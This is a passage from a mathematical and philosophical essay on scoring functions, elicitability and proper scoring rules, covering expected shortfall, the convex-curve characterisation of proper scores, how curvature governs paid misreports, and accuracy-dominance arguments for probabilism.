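3. The two equations together give S₁(x, a)/(a − x) = S₁(x, b)/(b − x). This holds for every a below x and every b above it, so the ratio is the same for all outcomes and depends only on x. Call it h(x).
4. So S₁(x, y) = h(x)(y − x).
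5. Let φ be a function whose second derivative is h. By S0 the score is zero at x = y, and by S1 it doesn't jump there, so integrating the slope from y to x recovers the whole score. Integration by parts turns ∫ h(u)(y − u) du into φ(x) + φ′(x)(y − x) − φ(y).
6. By S0 this is never above zero, so no tangent to φ rises above φ, which means φ is convex.

Any strictly convex φ rewards the mean, but the choice of φ affects how forecasts that miss the mean compare with each other. Setting φ(x) = −log x gives the QLIKE score, which financial econometricians regularly use to evaluate forecasts of variance, according to *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026). Suppose the true mean is 4 and two forecasters say 2 and 6.5. Under squared error, the first does better, losing 4 points relative to a perfect forecast while the second loses 6.25. Under QLIKE, the second does better, losing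 0.10 while the first loses 0.31.

Quantiles have their own family of scores. The α-quantile is, roughly, the number that the outcome has probability α of not exceeding, so the median is the 0.5-quantile. Under S0, S1 and S2 again, Thomson (1979) and Saerens (2000) showed that a score is consistent for the α-quantile if and only if it equals

−(1 − α)(g(x) − g(y)) when the report is at or above the outcome, and

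−α(g(y) − g(x)) when it is below,

for some function g that never decreases. With g(x) = x and α = ½, this is half the absolute error. With α = 0.9, each unit of underestimate costs nine times as much as a unit of overestimate, so the umbrella seller would report 10. These scores usually have a corner where the report meets the outcome, which is why S2 makes an exception for that point.

The exact-hit score lies outside both families, because it jumps at the outcome and so fails S1.

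### Features that no score can reward

A feature is elicitable if some scoring function is strictly consistent for it, and several well-known features are not elicitable. Osband found a simple test that every elicitable feature must pass. If the feature has the same value under two beliefs, it must also have that value under any mixture of them. This property is called having convex level sets.

Suppose a feature has a strictly consistent score and equals t under two beliefs. Ziegel (2013), in *Coherence and elicitability*, gives a short proof that the feature also equals t under any mixture of them. By strict consistency, t has the highest expected score under each belief. The expected score under a mixture is a weighted average of the expected scores under the two beliefs, so t has the highest expected score there too. By strict consistency again, the feature equals t under the mixture.

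The variance fails the test because two beliefs can have the same variance while a mixture of them has a different one. If someone is certain that the outcome will be 0, their belief has a variance of zero, and the same is true if they are certain that it will be 10. But a belief that gives each outcome a probability of one half has a variance of 25. So if we ask for the variance alone, no score can make honesty strictly best for all beliefs.

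Conditional value-at-risk, a popular measure of financial risk that also goes by the name expected shortfall, fails too. At the 90% level it is the average loss in the worst tenth of cases. Gneiting proved that it isn't elicitable by constructing two beliefs of the following kind:

| Loss | Belief 1 | Belief 2 | Half-and-half mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.025 |
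| 40 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 60 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.025 |

The worst tenth averages 60 under both beliefs. It is half losses of 20 and half losses of 100 under the first, and all losses of 60 under the second. In the mixture, the worst tenth includes all the losses of 100 and 60 and some of the losses of 40, and averages 65. A consistent score would have to make 60 the best report under both beliefs, and therefore under the mixture, but the correct report for the mixture is 65.

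This mattered to bank regulators because, as Ziegel notes, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision had been looking into replacing value-at-risk, which is a quantile and so elicitable, with expected shortfall. One reason to switch was that expected shortfall reflects the size of extreme losses. Ziegel extended Gneiting's result to spectral risk measures, which average the quantiles and give more weight to the worse ones, and showed that the only elicitable one is the plain expected loss.

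Expectiles avoid this problem. An expectile is the number that minimises expected squared error when the score weights overestimates and underestimates differently. Ziegel shows that some expectiles are coherent, which means, among other things, that the measured risk of two merged portfolios is never greater than the sum of their separate risks.

Another solution is to ask for two numbers. *Using scoring functions to evaluate point process forecasts* (Brehmer, Gneiting and colleagues, 2021) explains how this works for the variance. A forecaster can report the mean of the outcome and the mean of its square, which are both elicitable because they are means. The variance is the second number minus the square of the first, so the forecaster can instead report the mean and the variance, and we can score that report by converting it back to the two means.

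Expected shortfall has no such conversion, but Fissler and Ziegel (2015) proved in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* that it is elicitable together with value-at-risk under mild conditions. The earlier objection does not apply to this pair, because the two beliefs in the table have the same expected shortfall but different 90% quantiles.

Passing Osband's test doesn't guarantee that a score exists. Steinwart, Pasin and colleagues (2014) showed in *Elicitation and Identification of Properties* that passing is enough if the feature varies continuously with the belief, small changes to any belief can push the feature up or down, and the beliefs meet some technical restrictions. The mode isn't continuous, because adding a tiny bump to a nearly flat distribution can move it a long way.

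With a finite list of outcomes, the exact-hit score rewards reporting the mode, the most probable outcome. Gneiting (2017) showed in *When is the mode functional the Bayes classifier?* that it is essentially the only score that does. If a score penalizes some mistakes more than others, the most probable outcome is no longer the best report for some beliefs.

The exact-hit score is useless for quantities that vary continuously, because every report has zero chance of matching the outcome exactly and therefore the same expected score. A score that gives credit for landing within a distance c of the outcome rewards reporting the midpoint of the most probable interval of length 2c, which can differ slightly from the mode. Gneiting's earlier paper left open whether some other score could reward the mode itself. Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021), in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal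 distributions?*, proved that no score can, even if every belief has a continuous probability density with a single peak.

Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler's proof uses nearly flat distributions. If a belief spreads its probability almost evenly over an interval, with a slight peak at one point, a consistent score must make that point a better report than a second point in the interval. If the peak is at the second point instead, the second must be the better report. As both beliefs flatten out, they approach the same even distribution, so the two reports must tie under that distribution. Because this holds for every interval and every pair of points in it, they deduce that the report doesn't affect the score, except at outcomes that have probability zero. Such a score can't be strictly consistent for anything that varies from one belief to another.

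### Two remedies

Gneiting prefers that forecasters give full probability distributions. If they must give a single number, he recommends either telling them the scoring function in advance or telling them which feature of the distribution to report and scoring them with a function that is consistent for that feature.

Forecasters who know which score will be used can all do what Mr. Bayes did, but the report that scores best may not be the number readers think they are getting. Taggart and Loveday (2026), in *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour*, found this problem with SEEPS, which meteorologists widely use to evaluate rainfall forecasts from physics-based and machine-learning models. SEEPS is meant to be equitable, which means that a forecaster who issues the same forecast every day should get the same average score, whatever that forecast is.

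The simplest score of this kind grades yes-or-no forecasts of an event such as heavy rain. The penalty is α for a miss and 1 − α for a false alarm. The score is equitable only if α equals the long-run share of days without heavy rain. A forecaster who thinks heavy rain has probability q expects a penalty of (1 − α)(1 − q) if she forecasts it and αq if she doesn't, so she should forecast it whenever q is greater than 1 − α, the long-run frequency of heavy rain. If she thinks the chance is 30%, she should forecast heavy rain in a place where it falls on 10% of days, but not in a place where it falls on 50%. Taggart and Loveday show that SEEPS can likewise favour much wetter forecasts in dry climates and much drier ones in wet climates when the underlying beliefs are identical.

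With the other remedy, forecasters don't have to work out the best report themselves, and readers know what the number means. It only works for elicitable features, and the organiser has to choose a matching score. In a synthetic experiment in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026), scoring median forecasts by absolute error restored the correct ranking of the forecasters, although one pairwise difference wasn't statistically significant.

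One forecast can't always do best on several scores at once. The US Census Bureau planned to check its population estimates against the 2010 census with five measures of accuracy, including root mean squared error and mean absolute percentage error. Gneiting points out that these two are consistent for different features of the probability distribution, so the Bureau's scientists couldn't design one set of estimates to do best on both. For forecasting competitions that use several such scores, he suggests letting entrants submit a separate number for each.

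## Slope and curvature of a proper score

Two earlier constructions started from a convex curve and its tangents, one to produce a discontinuous strictly proper score and the other to produce the scores that reward reporting a mean. Every proper score comes from a convex curve. The curvature determines how much a forecaster loses by a small misreport, and therefore how much someone else would have to pay her to make one.

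### The curve behind every proper score

Let G(q) = S(q, q) be the expected score of an honest report when the belief is q. For a yes-or-no event such as rain, a score is proper if and only if G is convex and

S(p, q) = G(p) + g(p)(q − p),

where g(p) is the slope of G at p. The score is strictly proper if and only if G is strictly convex. If G has a corner at p, g(p) can be the slope of any line that touches the graph there without rising above it.

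The theorem goes back to McCarthy and Savage. Savage described his version as "figurative", and Gneiting and Raftery gave a rigorous one. Their version requires finite scores, except that a forecaster may score minus infinity if she assigned zero probability to the outcome that occurred, as under the logarithmic score.

Setting q to 1 and then to 0 gives the score for rain and the score for a dry day. Subtracting the second from the first shows that g(p) = S(p, rain) − S(p, dry), so the slope is the difference that rain makes to the forecaster's score. Someone who reports 0.7 under the Brier score gets −0.09 if it rains and −0.49 if it doesn't, so the slope there is 0.40.

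Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, explains the theorem with a graph of expected score against the probability of rain. For the Brier score, an honest report of q has expected score G(q) = −q(1 − q), a shallow bowl that is 0 at both ends and −0.25 in the middle. The tangent to this curve at 0.7 gives the two scores for a report of 0.7: −0.09 if it rains, at the right end, and −0.49 if it doesn't, at the left end. A forecaster who reports 0.7 but believes something else expects the height of the tangent at her belief. If she believes 0.5, she expects −0.29 from reporting 0.7 and −0.25 from reporting 0.5, so the misreport lowers her expected score by 0.04.

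With three or more outcomes, a flat plane takes the place of the ruler, and the theorem still holds.

### Proof for a yes-or-no event

The tangent argument for the score that jumps already proves one direction. A tangent to a convex curve never rises above the curve, so no report has a higher expected score than the honest one. If the curve is strictly convex, every other report has a lower expected score.

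The other direction starts from a proper score and recovers the curve.

1. Fix a report p. Its expected score is q S(p, rain) + (1 − q) S(p, dry), which is a straight line in q. Each report therefore has its own line.
2. Because the score is proper, no line is higher at q than the line for the report q. This means that G(q) is the height of the highest line at q, and the graph of G is the upper edge of the whole collection.
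3. That upper edge is convex. Pick a point between two beliefs a and b, and take the line that is highest at that point. Its height there is a weighted average of its heights at a and b, and G is at least as high as the line at both. G at the point is therefore no higher than the same weighted average of G(a) and G(b).
4. The line for report p meets the graph at p and is nowhere above it, so it is a tangent at p. Writing g(p) for its slope gives the formula.
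5. If G had a straight stretch, a tangent from inside the stretch would run along all of it, and one report would be optimal for several beliefs. A strictly proper score rules this out, so its G is strictly convex.

A convex G does not make a score proper unless the line for each report is also tangent to G. Under the linear score, an honest forecaster with belief q expects q² + (1 − q)², which is convex. At 0.7 this curve has slope 0.8, but the line for a report of 0.7 has slope 0.4, so the line crosses the curve there. A forecaster who believes 0.6 therefore expects 0.54 from reporting 0.7 but only 0.52 from reporting 0.6.

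### Straight stretches

Under the zero-one score, G(q) is the larger of q and 1 − q. The graph is a V, and all reports on the same arm share a tangent line, which is why a forecaster who believed 0.7 was indifferent between all reports above one half.

The straight stretches can be much shorter. Suppose the newspaper rounds every report to the nearest tenth and then applies the Brier score. This rule is still proper, because the tenth nearest to the forecaster's belief has the highest expected score. But the bowl is now a chain of short straight pieces. Anyone whose belief is between 0.65 and 0.75 can report any number in that range and expect the same score, so the rule gives no incentive to report a second decimal place.

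### The expected score has one peak

If G has a second derivative, we can find how the expected score changes as the forecaster moves her report:

d/dp [G(p) + G′(p)(q − p)] = G′(p) + G″(p)(q − p) − G′(p) = G″(p)(q − p).

The curvature G″ is 2 everywhere for the Brier score and 1/(p(1 − p)) for the logarithmic score. These values give the two derivatives worked out at the start.

A convex curve never has negative curvature, so the slope of the expected score can't be negative when the report is below the belief or positive when it is above. Under a strictly proper score, the curvature can be zero at isolated points but not over a whole interval. The expected score therefore rises until the report reaches the belief and falls after that, with no other local maximum.

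Moving a report toward the forecaster's belief improves her expected score even when the convex curve has corners, as it does for the score that jumps at one half. Of two reports below the belief, the higher one has the steeper tangent, because the slope of a convex curve only increases. At the higher report, this tangent touches the curve and the other tangent is below it. The steeper tangent therefore stays above the other at every higher belief, including the forecaster's, so the higher report gives her a better expected score.

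In a proper score, the expected gain and loss from a small change in the report must cancel when the report matches the forecaster's belief. As the report p rises, the score for rain increases at the rate (1 − p)G″(p) and the score for a dry day decreases at the rate pG″(p). At a report of 0.7, the ratio of these rates is 3 to 7. A forecaster who believes the probability of rain is 0.7 weights the first rate by 0.7 and the second by 0.3, so the weighted rates cancel. Under the linear score, the two rates are equal at every report, so the weighted rates cancel only for a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.5.

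Having its maximum at the outcome is not enough to give a score this protection. The umbrella seller thought he would sell 0, 3 or 10 umbrellas, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Suppose his score for forecasting x when he sells y is e^(−(x − y)²), where e is about 2.718. This score is smooth and has its only peak at the outcome, where it equals 1, but a forecast that is off by three umbrellas scores almost 0. His expected score has three peaks, very close to 0, 3 and 10, with heights of about 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Improving his forecast in small steps will take him from 8 to about 10, and from 5 to about 3. He will reach the best forecast, near 0, only if he starts below about 1.56.

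A strictly proper score guarantees a single peak in the expected score only as a function of the report itself. There may be several peaks if a forecaster controls her report indirectly, say by turning a dial on a forecasting machine. Suppose the machine's forecast rises to 0.4, dips to 0.3 and then climbs to 0.9 as she turns the dial. If she is cautious and believes the probability is 0.7, she will stop at 0.4, because turning the dial further would at first lower her expected score.

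### Buying a misreport

Now suppose an umbrella shop pays the forecaster b for each unit of probability she reports, whether or not it rains. A report of p brings her bp on top of her score. The slope of her total is G″(p)(q − p) + b, and setting it to zero gives

p = q + b/G″(p).

The shop's payment moves her report by b divided by the curvature. Under the Brier score, the shift is b/2 whatever she believes. Under the logarithmic score, her report p solves the quadratic equation p = q + bp(1 − p), where q is her belief.

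The table below also includes the spherical score, which is the probability given to what happened, divided by √(p² + (1 − p)²). Its curvature is 1/(2p² − 2p + 1)^(3/2), which is about 2.8 at one half and falls to 1 at the edges. With b = 0.1, the best reports are:

| Belief | Brier | Logarithmic | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.055 | 0.120 |
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.525 | 0.536 |
| 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.954 | 1.00 |

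The differences between columns partly reflect the choice of units. Multiplying a score by ten multiplies its curvature by ten, so the same payment moves the report much less. On Brier's own doubled scale, a belief of 0.50 becomes a report of 0.525, as it does under the logarithmic score. But in any units, the Brier score has the same curvature at 0.95 as at 0.50, while the logarithmic score's curvature grows without limit towards 0 and 1.

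If the newspaper's readers know about the Brier score and the shop's payment, they can recover the belief behind most reports by subtracting 0.05. They can't do this with a report of 1, because everyone whose belief is 0.95 or higher will report 1.

Let G(q) be the expected score of a forecaster who honestly reports a belief q. If a shop pays the forecaster bd to shift the report by a small amount d, the shift lowers the expected score by about ½G″(q)d². Halving d halves the payment but quarters the loss, so under a smooth score even a low rate b makes some misreporting profitable. The most profitable misreport is smaller where the curvature G″(q) is greater.

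Oesterheld and colleagues use the same kind of fraction, an incentive divided by the curvature of G, to bound how far off a report can be when the forecast affects the outcome.

### Strictly proper but flat in the middle

Strict propriety puts no positive lower limit on the curvature. The curve G(p) = (p − ½)⁴ is strictly convex, so it gives a strictly proper score, but its curvature, 12(p − ½)², is zero at p = ½.

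Suppose the forecaster believes 0.50 and the shop pays only b = 0.01. Under the fourth-power score, her best report satisfies 12(p − ½)³ = 0.01, so she reports about 0.594. Under the Brier score, the same payment would have moved her report to 0.505. The fourth-power score has a smaller range, but if it is multiplied by four, so that G varies as much as it does for the Brier score, her best report is still 0.559.

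The flat spot also affects forecasters whose belief isn't one half. Suppose a forecaster believes 0.40 and the shop pays her just 0.001 per unit on the original scale. Her total has two peaks, one near 0.410 and a slightly higher one near 0.526, with a dip at 0.464 between them. If she compares all possible reports, she will choose the higher peak and tell readers that rain is more likely than not, even though she believes the opposite. If she starts from her belief and moves in small steps that raise her total, she will stop at 0.410.

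A gradual learner can get stuck at a report of one half even if nobody pays her. Suppose she believes 0.7, starts from a report of 0.45 and takes steps in proportion to the slope of her expected score. The slope is 0.0075 at 0.45 and 0.00025 at 0.49, compared with 0.5 and 0.42 under the Brier score. Unless her steps are large, she creeps towards one half and never gets past it, because the slope there is zero. One half still isn't a peak, since slightly higher reports have a higher expected score.

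### Curvature as the weight on decisions

People use forecasts to make decisions, and this gives curvature a practical meaning. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, describes a woman called Alice who is choosing whether to take an umbrella. Her payoffs are:

| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | −1 | −2 |
| No umbrella | −4 | 0 |

If she thinks rain has probability q, she expects a payoff of q − 2 with the umbrella and −4q without it, so she should take it when q is above 0.4. The wrong choice lowers her payoff by 3 if it rains and by 2 if it stays dry. Dividing these losses by their total of 5 gives 0.6 and 0.4.

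In any choice between two actions that depends on rain, one action is better if the probability of rain is above some threshold t, and the other is better if it is below. If we scale the two possible losses to sum to 1, the wrong choice loses 1 − t if it rains and t if it doesn't. We can turn this into a score for forecasts by penalizing a forecaster for the losses of someone who acts on her report. The score is proper because nobody can expect to do better by acting on a probability she doesn't believe. It isn't strictly proper, because all reports on the same side of t lead to the same action. For a forecaster who believes the probability is q, a report on the other side of t raises the expected penalty by |q − t|.

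Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, connected these choices with proper scores. As long as the score meets some continuity conditions, it is a weighted total of the threshold scores, apart from constants that the report can't change. If w(t) is the weight on threshold t, then

S(p, rain) = S(1, rain) − ∫ₚ¹ (1 − t) w(t) dt, and

S(p, dry) = S(0, dry) − ∫₀ᵖ t w(t) dt.

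Differentiating these gives (1 − p)w(p) for rain and −pw(p) for a dry day. These match the rates found earlier, with w in place of G″, so the weight on each threshold equals the curvature of G at that threshold. The score is strictly proper if every interval of thresholds, however short, has positive weight.

The decision thresholds also explain the slope formula, G″(p)(q − p). When a forecaster who believes q raises her report past p, she changes only the decisions with a threshold of p. The change is worth q − p to her in expectation, and the score gives it weight G″(p). Someone who believes 0.5 and reports 0.7 gets only the decisions with thresholds between those two numbers wrong. Under the Brier score, these mistakes lower her expected score by ∫ 2(t − 0.5) dt from 0.5 to 0.7, which is 0.04. This equals the gap at 0.5 between G and its tangent line at 0.7.

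Schervish wanted a way to compare forecasters. Two proper scores can rank the same forecasters differently because they weight thresholds differently. Suppose it rains on two days. One forecaster reported rain probabilities of 1 and 0.01, and another reported 0.3 and 0.25. The first has the better total Brier score, −0.98 against −1.05, but the second has the better total logarithmic score, −2.59 against −4.61. People with thresholds between 0.01 and 0.25 would have done better to follow the second forecaster, and people with thresholds above 0.3 the first. The logarithmic score puts much more weight on the very low thresholds, where the report of 0.01 led to worse decisions. If one forecaster had been at least as good at every threshold, no proper score could have ranked her below the other.

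### Kinks

The weight can be concentrated at a few beliefs. Wu (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, draws G for a person with three possible actions. The expected payoff of each action is a straight line in her belief, and G is the upper edge of the three lines. Suppose Alice can also stay at home, with a payoff of 0 if it rains and −5 if it doesn't. She should go out without an umbrella when her belief is below 0.4, take the umbrella between 0.4 and 0.75, and stay at home above 0.75. Her G has three straight pieces joined by kinks at 0.4 and 0.75.

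All the weight is at the kinks, and the jump in slope at each kink equals the stakes of that decision. At 0.4 the slope rises from −4 to 1, a jump of 5, which is the total Levinstein divided by. At 0.75 it rises from 1 to 5, a jump of 4. A forecaster who is paid Alice's payoff has a reason to be on the right side of 0.4 and 0.75, but no reason to distinguish 0.5 from 0.6.

Wu also proves the converse, that any proper score is the payoff in some decision, by treating each possible report as an action.

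A curve can have a kink as well as ordinary curvature. The score that jumped at one half came from G(p) = p² + |p − ½|, which puts a uniform weight of 2 across all thresholds and an additional point mass of 2 at one half. When a forecaster's report and belief are on opposite sides of one half, the point mass lowers her expected score by an additional amount equal to twice the distance from her belief to one half. This is why the slip from 0.51 to 0.49 caused such a large loss.

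Such a lump can partly protect a report from the umbrella shop's influence. With b = 0.1, a forecaster who believes 0.48 would report 0.53 under the Brier score. Under the kinked score, crossing one half adds an expected penalty of 0.04 and gains her less than 0.001, so she reports just below one half. Almost everyone with a belief between 0.45 and one half does the same, so readers can't tell their beliefs apart.

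### Choosing a score by the decisions ahead

Levinstein uses Schervish's theorem to answer two questions about accuracy. The first is why we should exclude the absolute score, which isn't proper but looks like a natural measure of distance from the truth. Many philosophers who value accuracy for its own sake rely on strictly proper scores, but Levinstein doubts that considering accuracy alone can explain this exclusion. The second question, which would remain even if it could, is how to choose among the infinitely many strictly proper scores.

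His answer begins with a person who maximises expected utility but doesn't yet know which decisions she will face. She values a credence by the losses she expects from acting on it. The weight on each threshold is the probability density of facing a decision there multiplied by the expected stakes. The resulting score is proper, and it is strictly proper if she can't rule out any range of thresholds.

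Equal weights give the Brier score. In Levinstein's example, someone knows she will be offered a bet that pays $2 if an event happens, at a price drawn uniformly between $0 and $2. If the event is rain and she acts on a probability of 0.7, she buys whenever the price is below $1.40. Averaged over the possible prices, she gains $0.91 if it rains and loses $0.49 if it doesn't. These amounts equal her Brier scores in dollars, plus $1 if it rains.

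The logarithmic score suits someone whose important decisions have thresholds near 0 or 1. A homeowner who thinks the chance of a fire this year is 0.01 will pay far more for insurance than one who thinks it is 0.0001. Levinstein thinks the fit is imperfect, because the logarithmic score keeps adding weight as the probability shrinks, but he would make the same decisions at one chance in a million as at one in ten million. For rain he prefers something like the spherical score, with most of its weight near one half, since he doubts that any of his decisions about picnics or baseball tickets would depend on whether his credence was above 0.95.

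Levinstein derives propriety from the assumption that people choose the best action by their own credences, much as Peter Brown did in his argument for conditionalisation. This won't persuade someone who thinks accuracy matters apart from its uses, and Levinstein doesn't claim that it should. On his argument, the right score also depends on the person and the subject, so the same homeowner may need one score for fires and another for rain. Levinstein accepts this, and says that any proper score could be the right one in some context. He assumes that neither a person's credence nor her action changes the chance of the event, which is reasonable for rain and umbrellas but not for a promotion she might secure by bribing her boss.

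## Continuity and the step from valuing truth to strict propriety

Philosophers who value accuracy for its own sake can't rely on Levinstein's argument from decisions, so they need another reason to require strict propriety. They use strict propriety to argue that credences should obey the laws of probability, because credences that break those laws are needlessly inaccurate.

### How incoherence costs accuracy

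So far we have assumed that a forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.7 gives a dry day 0.3. Suppose instead that people can hold any credences. A person's credences are coherent if they obey the laws of probability. To be coherent, she must give credence 1 to anything that has to be true, and if A and B can't both be true, her credence in "A or B" must equal her credence in A plus her credence in B. Probabilism is the view that rational credences are coherent.

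Suppose someone has a credence of 0.7 that it will rain and 0.5 that it will stay dry. Scoring each credence with the Brier score and adding the results gives these totals:

| Credence in rain / in dry | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 / 0.5 | −0.34 | −0.74 |
| 0.6 / 0.4 | −0.32 | −0.72 |

The coherent pair does better by 0.02 whether or not it rains. Each pair can be plotted as a point on a graph, where the two possible truths are (1, 0) for rain and (0, 1) for dry, and the coherent pairs form the straight line between them. The point on that line nearest to (0.7, 0.5) is (0.6, 0.4), and the segment joining these two points meets the line at a right angle. By Pythagoras, the squared distance to either truth is greater from (0.7, 0.5) than from (0.6, 0.4) by 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

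One set of credences dominates another if it is more accurate in every possible world, meaning however things turn out. In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) give an example with two events, where the first can't happen without the second, as with a thunderstorm and rain. Someone who gives the storm 0.95 and rain 0.55 is incoherent. Credences of 0.6 and 0.9 dominate hers, scoring −0.17 against her −0.205 if there is a storm, −0.37 against −1.105 if it only rains, and −1.17 against −1.205 if it stays dry.

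Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1970s that under the Brier score, every incoherent set of credences is dominated by some coherent set. The philosopher James Joyce turned this kind of result into an argument for probabilism in 1998. He later wrote in *Accuracy and Coherence* that we can identify a few constraints that any reasonable measure of accuracy satisfies. Under every measure that satisfies them, incoherent credences are dominated and coherent ones are not, so incoherence is a defect even for someone who never bets or acts on her credences.

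The argument depends on which measures count as reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* shows that incoherent credences can dominate coherent ones under the absolute score. Suppose exactly one of three claims is true. Someone with a credence of one third in each is coherent and gets a total score of −4/3, while someone with a credence of 0 in all three is incoherent but gets the better score of −1, whichever claim is true.

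One of Joyce's 1998 constraints, a convexity condition, excluded the absolute score. It required the set of credences halfway between two equally accurate sets to be more accurate than either. Joyce argued that if one step doesn't improve accuracy, a second step of the same size in the same direction shouldn't either. Patrick Maher pointed out in 2002 that this argument only shows that the halfway set is at least as accurate. He proved that under this weaker condition, the dominance argument fails for some measures that satisfy Joyce's other constraints.

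### From truth-directedness to strict propriety

The usual argument for strict propriety has a similar gap. Suppose a person with a credence of 0.7 in rain expected a credence of 0.8 to be more accurate. She would have a reason to change her mind without any new evidence, which seems absurd. This argument rules out the absolute score, but it supports only weak propriety (called "proper" in earlier sections), because she would have no reason to switch if 0.8 tied with 0.7.

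In a short paper, Campbell-Moore and Levinstein (2021), in *Strict Propriety is Weak*, close the gap with two more premises:

- Strict truth-directedness: if at least one credence moves closer to the truth value of its claim, and none moves further away, the score improves. The truth value is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one.
- Additivity: the total score is the sum of a score for each credence, which depends only on that credence and on whether the claim is true.

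Together with weak propriety, these imply strict propriety. The curve G from the last section gives a short proof for finite scores.

1. Change a person's credence in rain and leave her other credences alone. By additivity, only the score for that credence changes. Weak propriety of the total therefore makes the rain score proper, and truth-directedness makes it rise whenever the credence moves towards the truth.
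2. Suppose the rain score isn't strictly proper. Then for some belief a, a different credence b has the same expected score as a.
3. The line for credence b meets G at b, and because of the tie it also meets G at a. Between those points G can't be above the line, because G is convex, and it can't be below the line, because the score is proper. So G is straight between a and b.
4. Take any credence c between a and b. Its line is a tangent to G at c, and the only tangent there runs along the straight stretch, so every credence between a and b has the same line.
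5. The two ends of a credence's line are its scores for a dry day and for rain. All the credences between a and b therefore get the same score if it rains, whereas truth-directedness requires the higher ones to get more. This is a contradiction, so the rain score is strictly proper.
6. The same holds for every other claim that could be true or false. For a claim that must be true, truth-directedness by itself makes 1 the best credence. A sum of strictly proper scores is strictly proper, because any departure from a person's coherent credences lowers at least one term and raises none.

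The proof needs no assumption about continuity. It does need truth-directedness over the whole range of credences, and a unique maximum at the truth is too weak a substitute. Consider a score that copies the Brier score for extreme credences but is flat in the middle:

| Credence p in rain | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to ¼ | ½ − (1 − p)² | −p² |
| ¼ to ¾ | −1/16 | −1/16 |
| ¾ to 1 | −(1 − p)² | ½ − p² |

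This score is continuous and proper, and its only maximum is at the truth, but it is not strictly proper. Its curve G has the same curvature near 0 and 1 as under the Brier score but is straight between ¼ and ¾, so a person who believes 0.7 expects the same score from any credence in that range.

The dominance argument fails with this score. Forecasts of 0.7 for rain and 0.5 for dry are incoherent, but their scores add up to −1/8 whether or not it rains, the same total as the coherent forecasts 0.6 and 0.4. No pair can score above −1/8 in both cases, because a person who thinks rain and dry equally likely expects at most −1/8 from any pair.

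Campbell-Moore and Levinstein call strict truth-directedness non-negotiable. Pruss, in *The Dialectics of Accuracy Arguments for Probabilism*, is less sure. He imagines a head injury that lowers someone's credence in tails from 0.50 to 0.49 and leaves her credence in heads at 0.50. If the coin lands heads, truth-directedness implies that the injury improved her credences, even though it made them incoherent.

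### Without additivity

Additivity does essential work in the proof. Pruss (2022), in *Truth-directedness and propriety of scoring rules does not imply strict propriety*, gives a smooth, bounded score that satisfies the other premises but isn't strictly proper. To score a person's credences in rain and dry, first replace them with the nearest coherent pair, and then apply the Brier score to that pair. The replacement credence in rain is

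(1 + credence in rain − credence in dry)/2.

The incoherent pair 0.7 and 0.5 becomes 0.6 and 0.4, so both pairs score −0.32 if it rains and −0.72 if it doesn't. The score is still truth-directed. If the person raises her credence in rain from 0.7 to 0.8, the replacement credence rises from 0.6 to 0.65, and her score if it rains improves to −0.245. The score is also proper, because every score it gives is the Brier score of some credences. But no coherent pair dominates 0.7 and 0.5. Pruss doesn't find additivity very plausible, so he concludes that Campbell-Moore and Levinstein's result adds little to the case for probabilism.

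Pettigrew once defended additivity by arguing that a credence function is only a collection of separate credences, so its accuracy should be the sum of theirs. He later called this a flimsy basis for an argument, because accuracy may also depend on how credences relate to each other. An additive score can reward some of these relations. For example, if two claims are both true, it seems better to have equal credences in them, and the Brier score gives −0.18 for credences of 0.7 and 0.7 but −0.26 for 0.9 and 0.5. Nobody has shown that additive scores can capture every relation that matters.

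Pruss describes a difference in closeness to the truth that additive scores can't capture. Alice and Darin are guessing Bob's age. Alice gives probability 0.9 to 77, 0.1 to 78 and 0 to every other single age. Darin does the same with 27 and 28. Their credences in all other claims about his age are identical, and both are incoherent. If Bob is 76, Alice seems closer to the truth, and if he is 26, Darin does. But they disagree only about the claims that he is 27, 28, 77 or 78, which are all false in both cases. The difference between their additive scores must therefore be the same whether Bob is 76 or 26.

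### Where continuity comes in

Strict propriety alone ensures that nothing dominates a coherent set of credences. A person with those credences expects every alternative to score worse, which she couldn't do if one of them scored better in every world. Predd and colleagues also proved the other half of the result, that every incoherent set is dominated by some coherent set, assuming that the score is additive and continuous as well as strictly proper.

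With only two possible worlds, you can do the proof by drawing a graph. A curve shows the total score that a coherent person expects from her own credences. For rain and dry under the Brier score, it is −2q(1 − q), where q is her credence in rain. A straight line shows the score she expects from the incoherent credences 0.7 in rain and 0.5 in dry, and it runs from −0.74 at q = 0 to −0.34 at q = 1. By strict propriety, the line is below the curve everywhere.

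If we raise the ruler without tilting it, it touches the curve at q = 0.6, after rising by 0.02. If the curve has only one tangent there, the raised line must be that tangent. Its two ends are then the scores of the coherent pair 0.6 and 0.4, so that pair scores 0.02 better in both worlds. If the ruler instead touches the curve at one end, the coherent pair gains at least as much as the ruler rose. With more than two worlds, Predd and colleagues use a generalised distance instead of the ruler to find the nearest coherent credences.

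If the score is continuous, the curve has only one tangent at each point. The slope of the curve at q is the score for rain minus the score for a dry day, so the curve can have a corner only where the score jumps. At a corner, a straight line may touch the curve at a slope that doesn't match the score of any coherent pair.

The strictly proper score that jumps at one half, from an earlier section, can produce this failure. Score both credences with the Brier score, and add the earlier even-odds bet of half a point on which side of one half the credence in rain should be. A credence of exactly one half counts as a bet on rain. The total is additive and strictly proper. Here are the scores of one incoherent pair and two coherent ones:

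| Credence in rain / in dry | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.6 | −0.11 | −0.91 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.49 / 0.51 | −1.02 | 0.02 |

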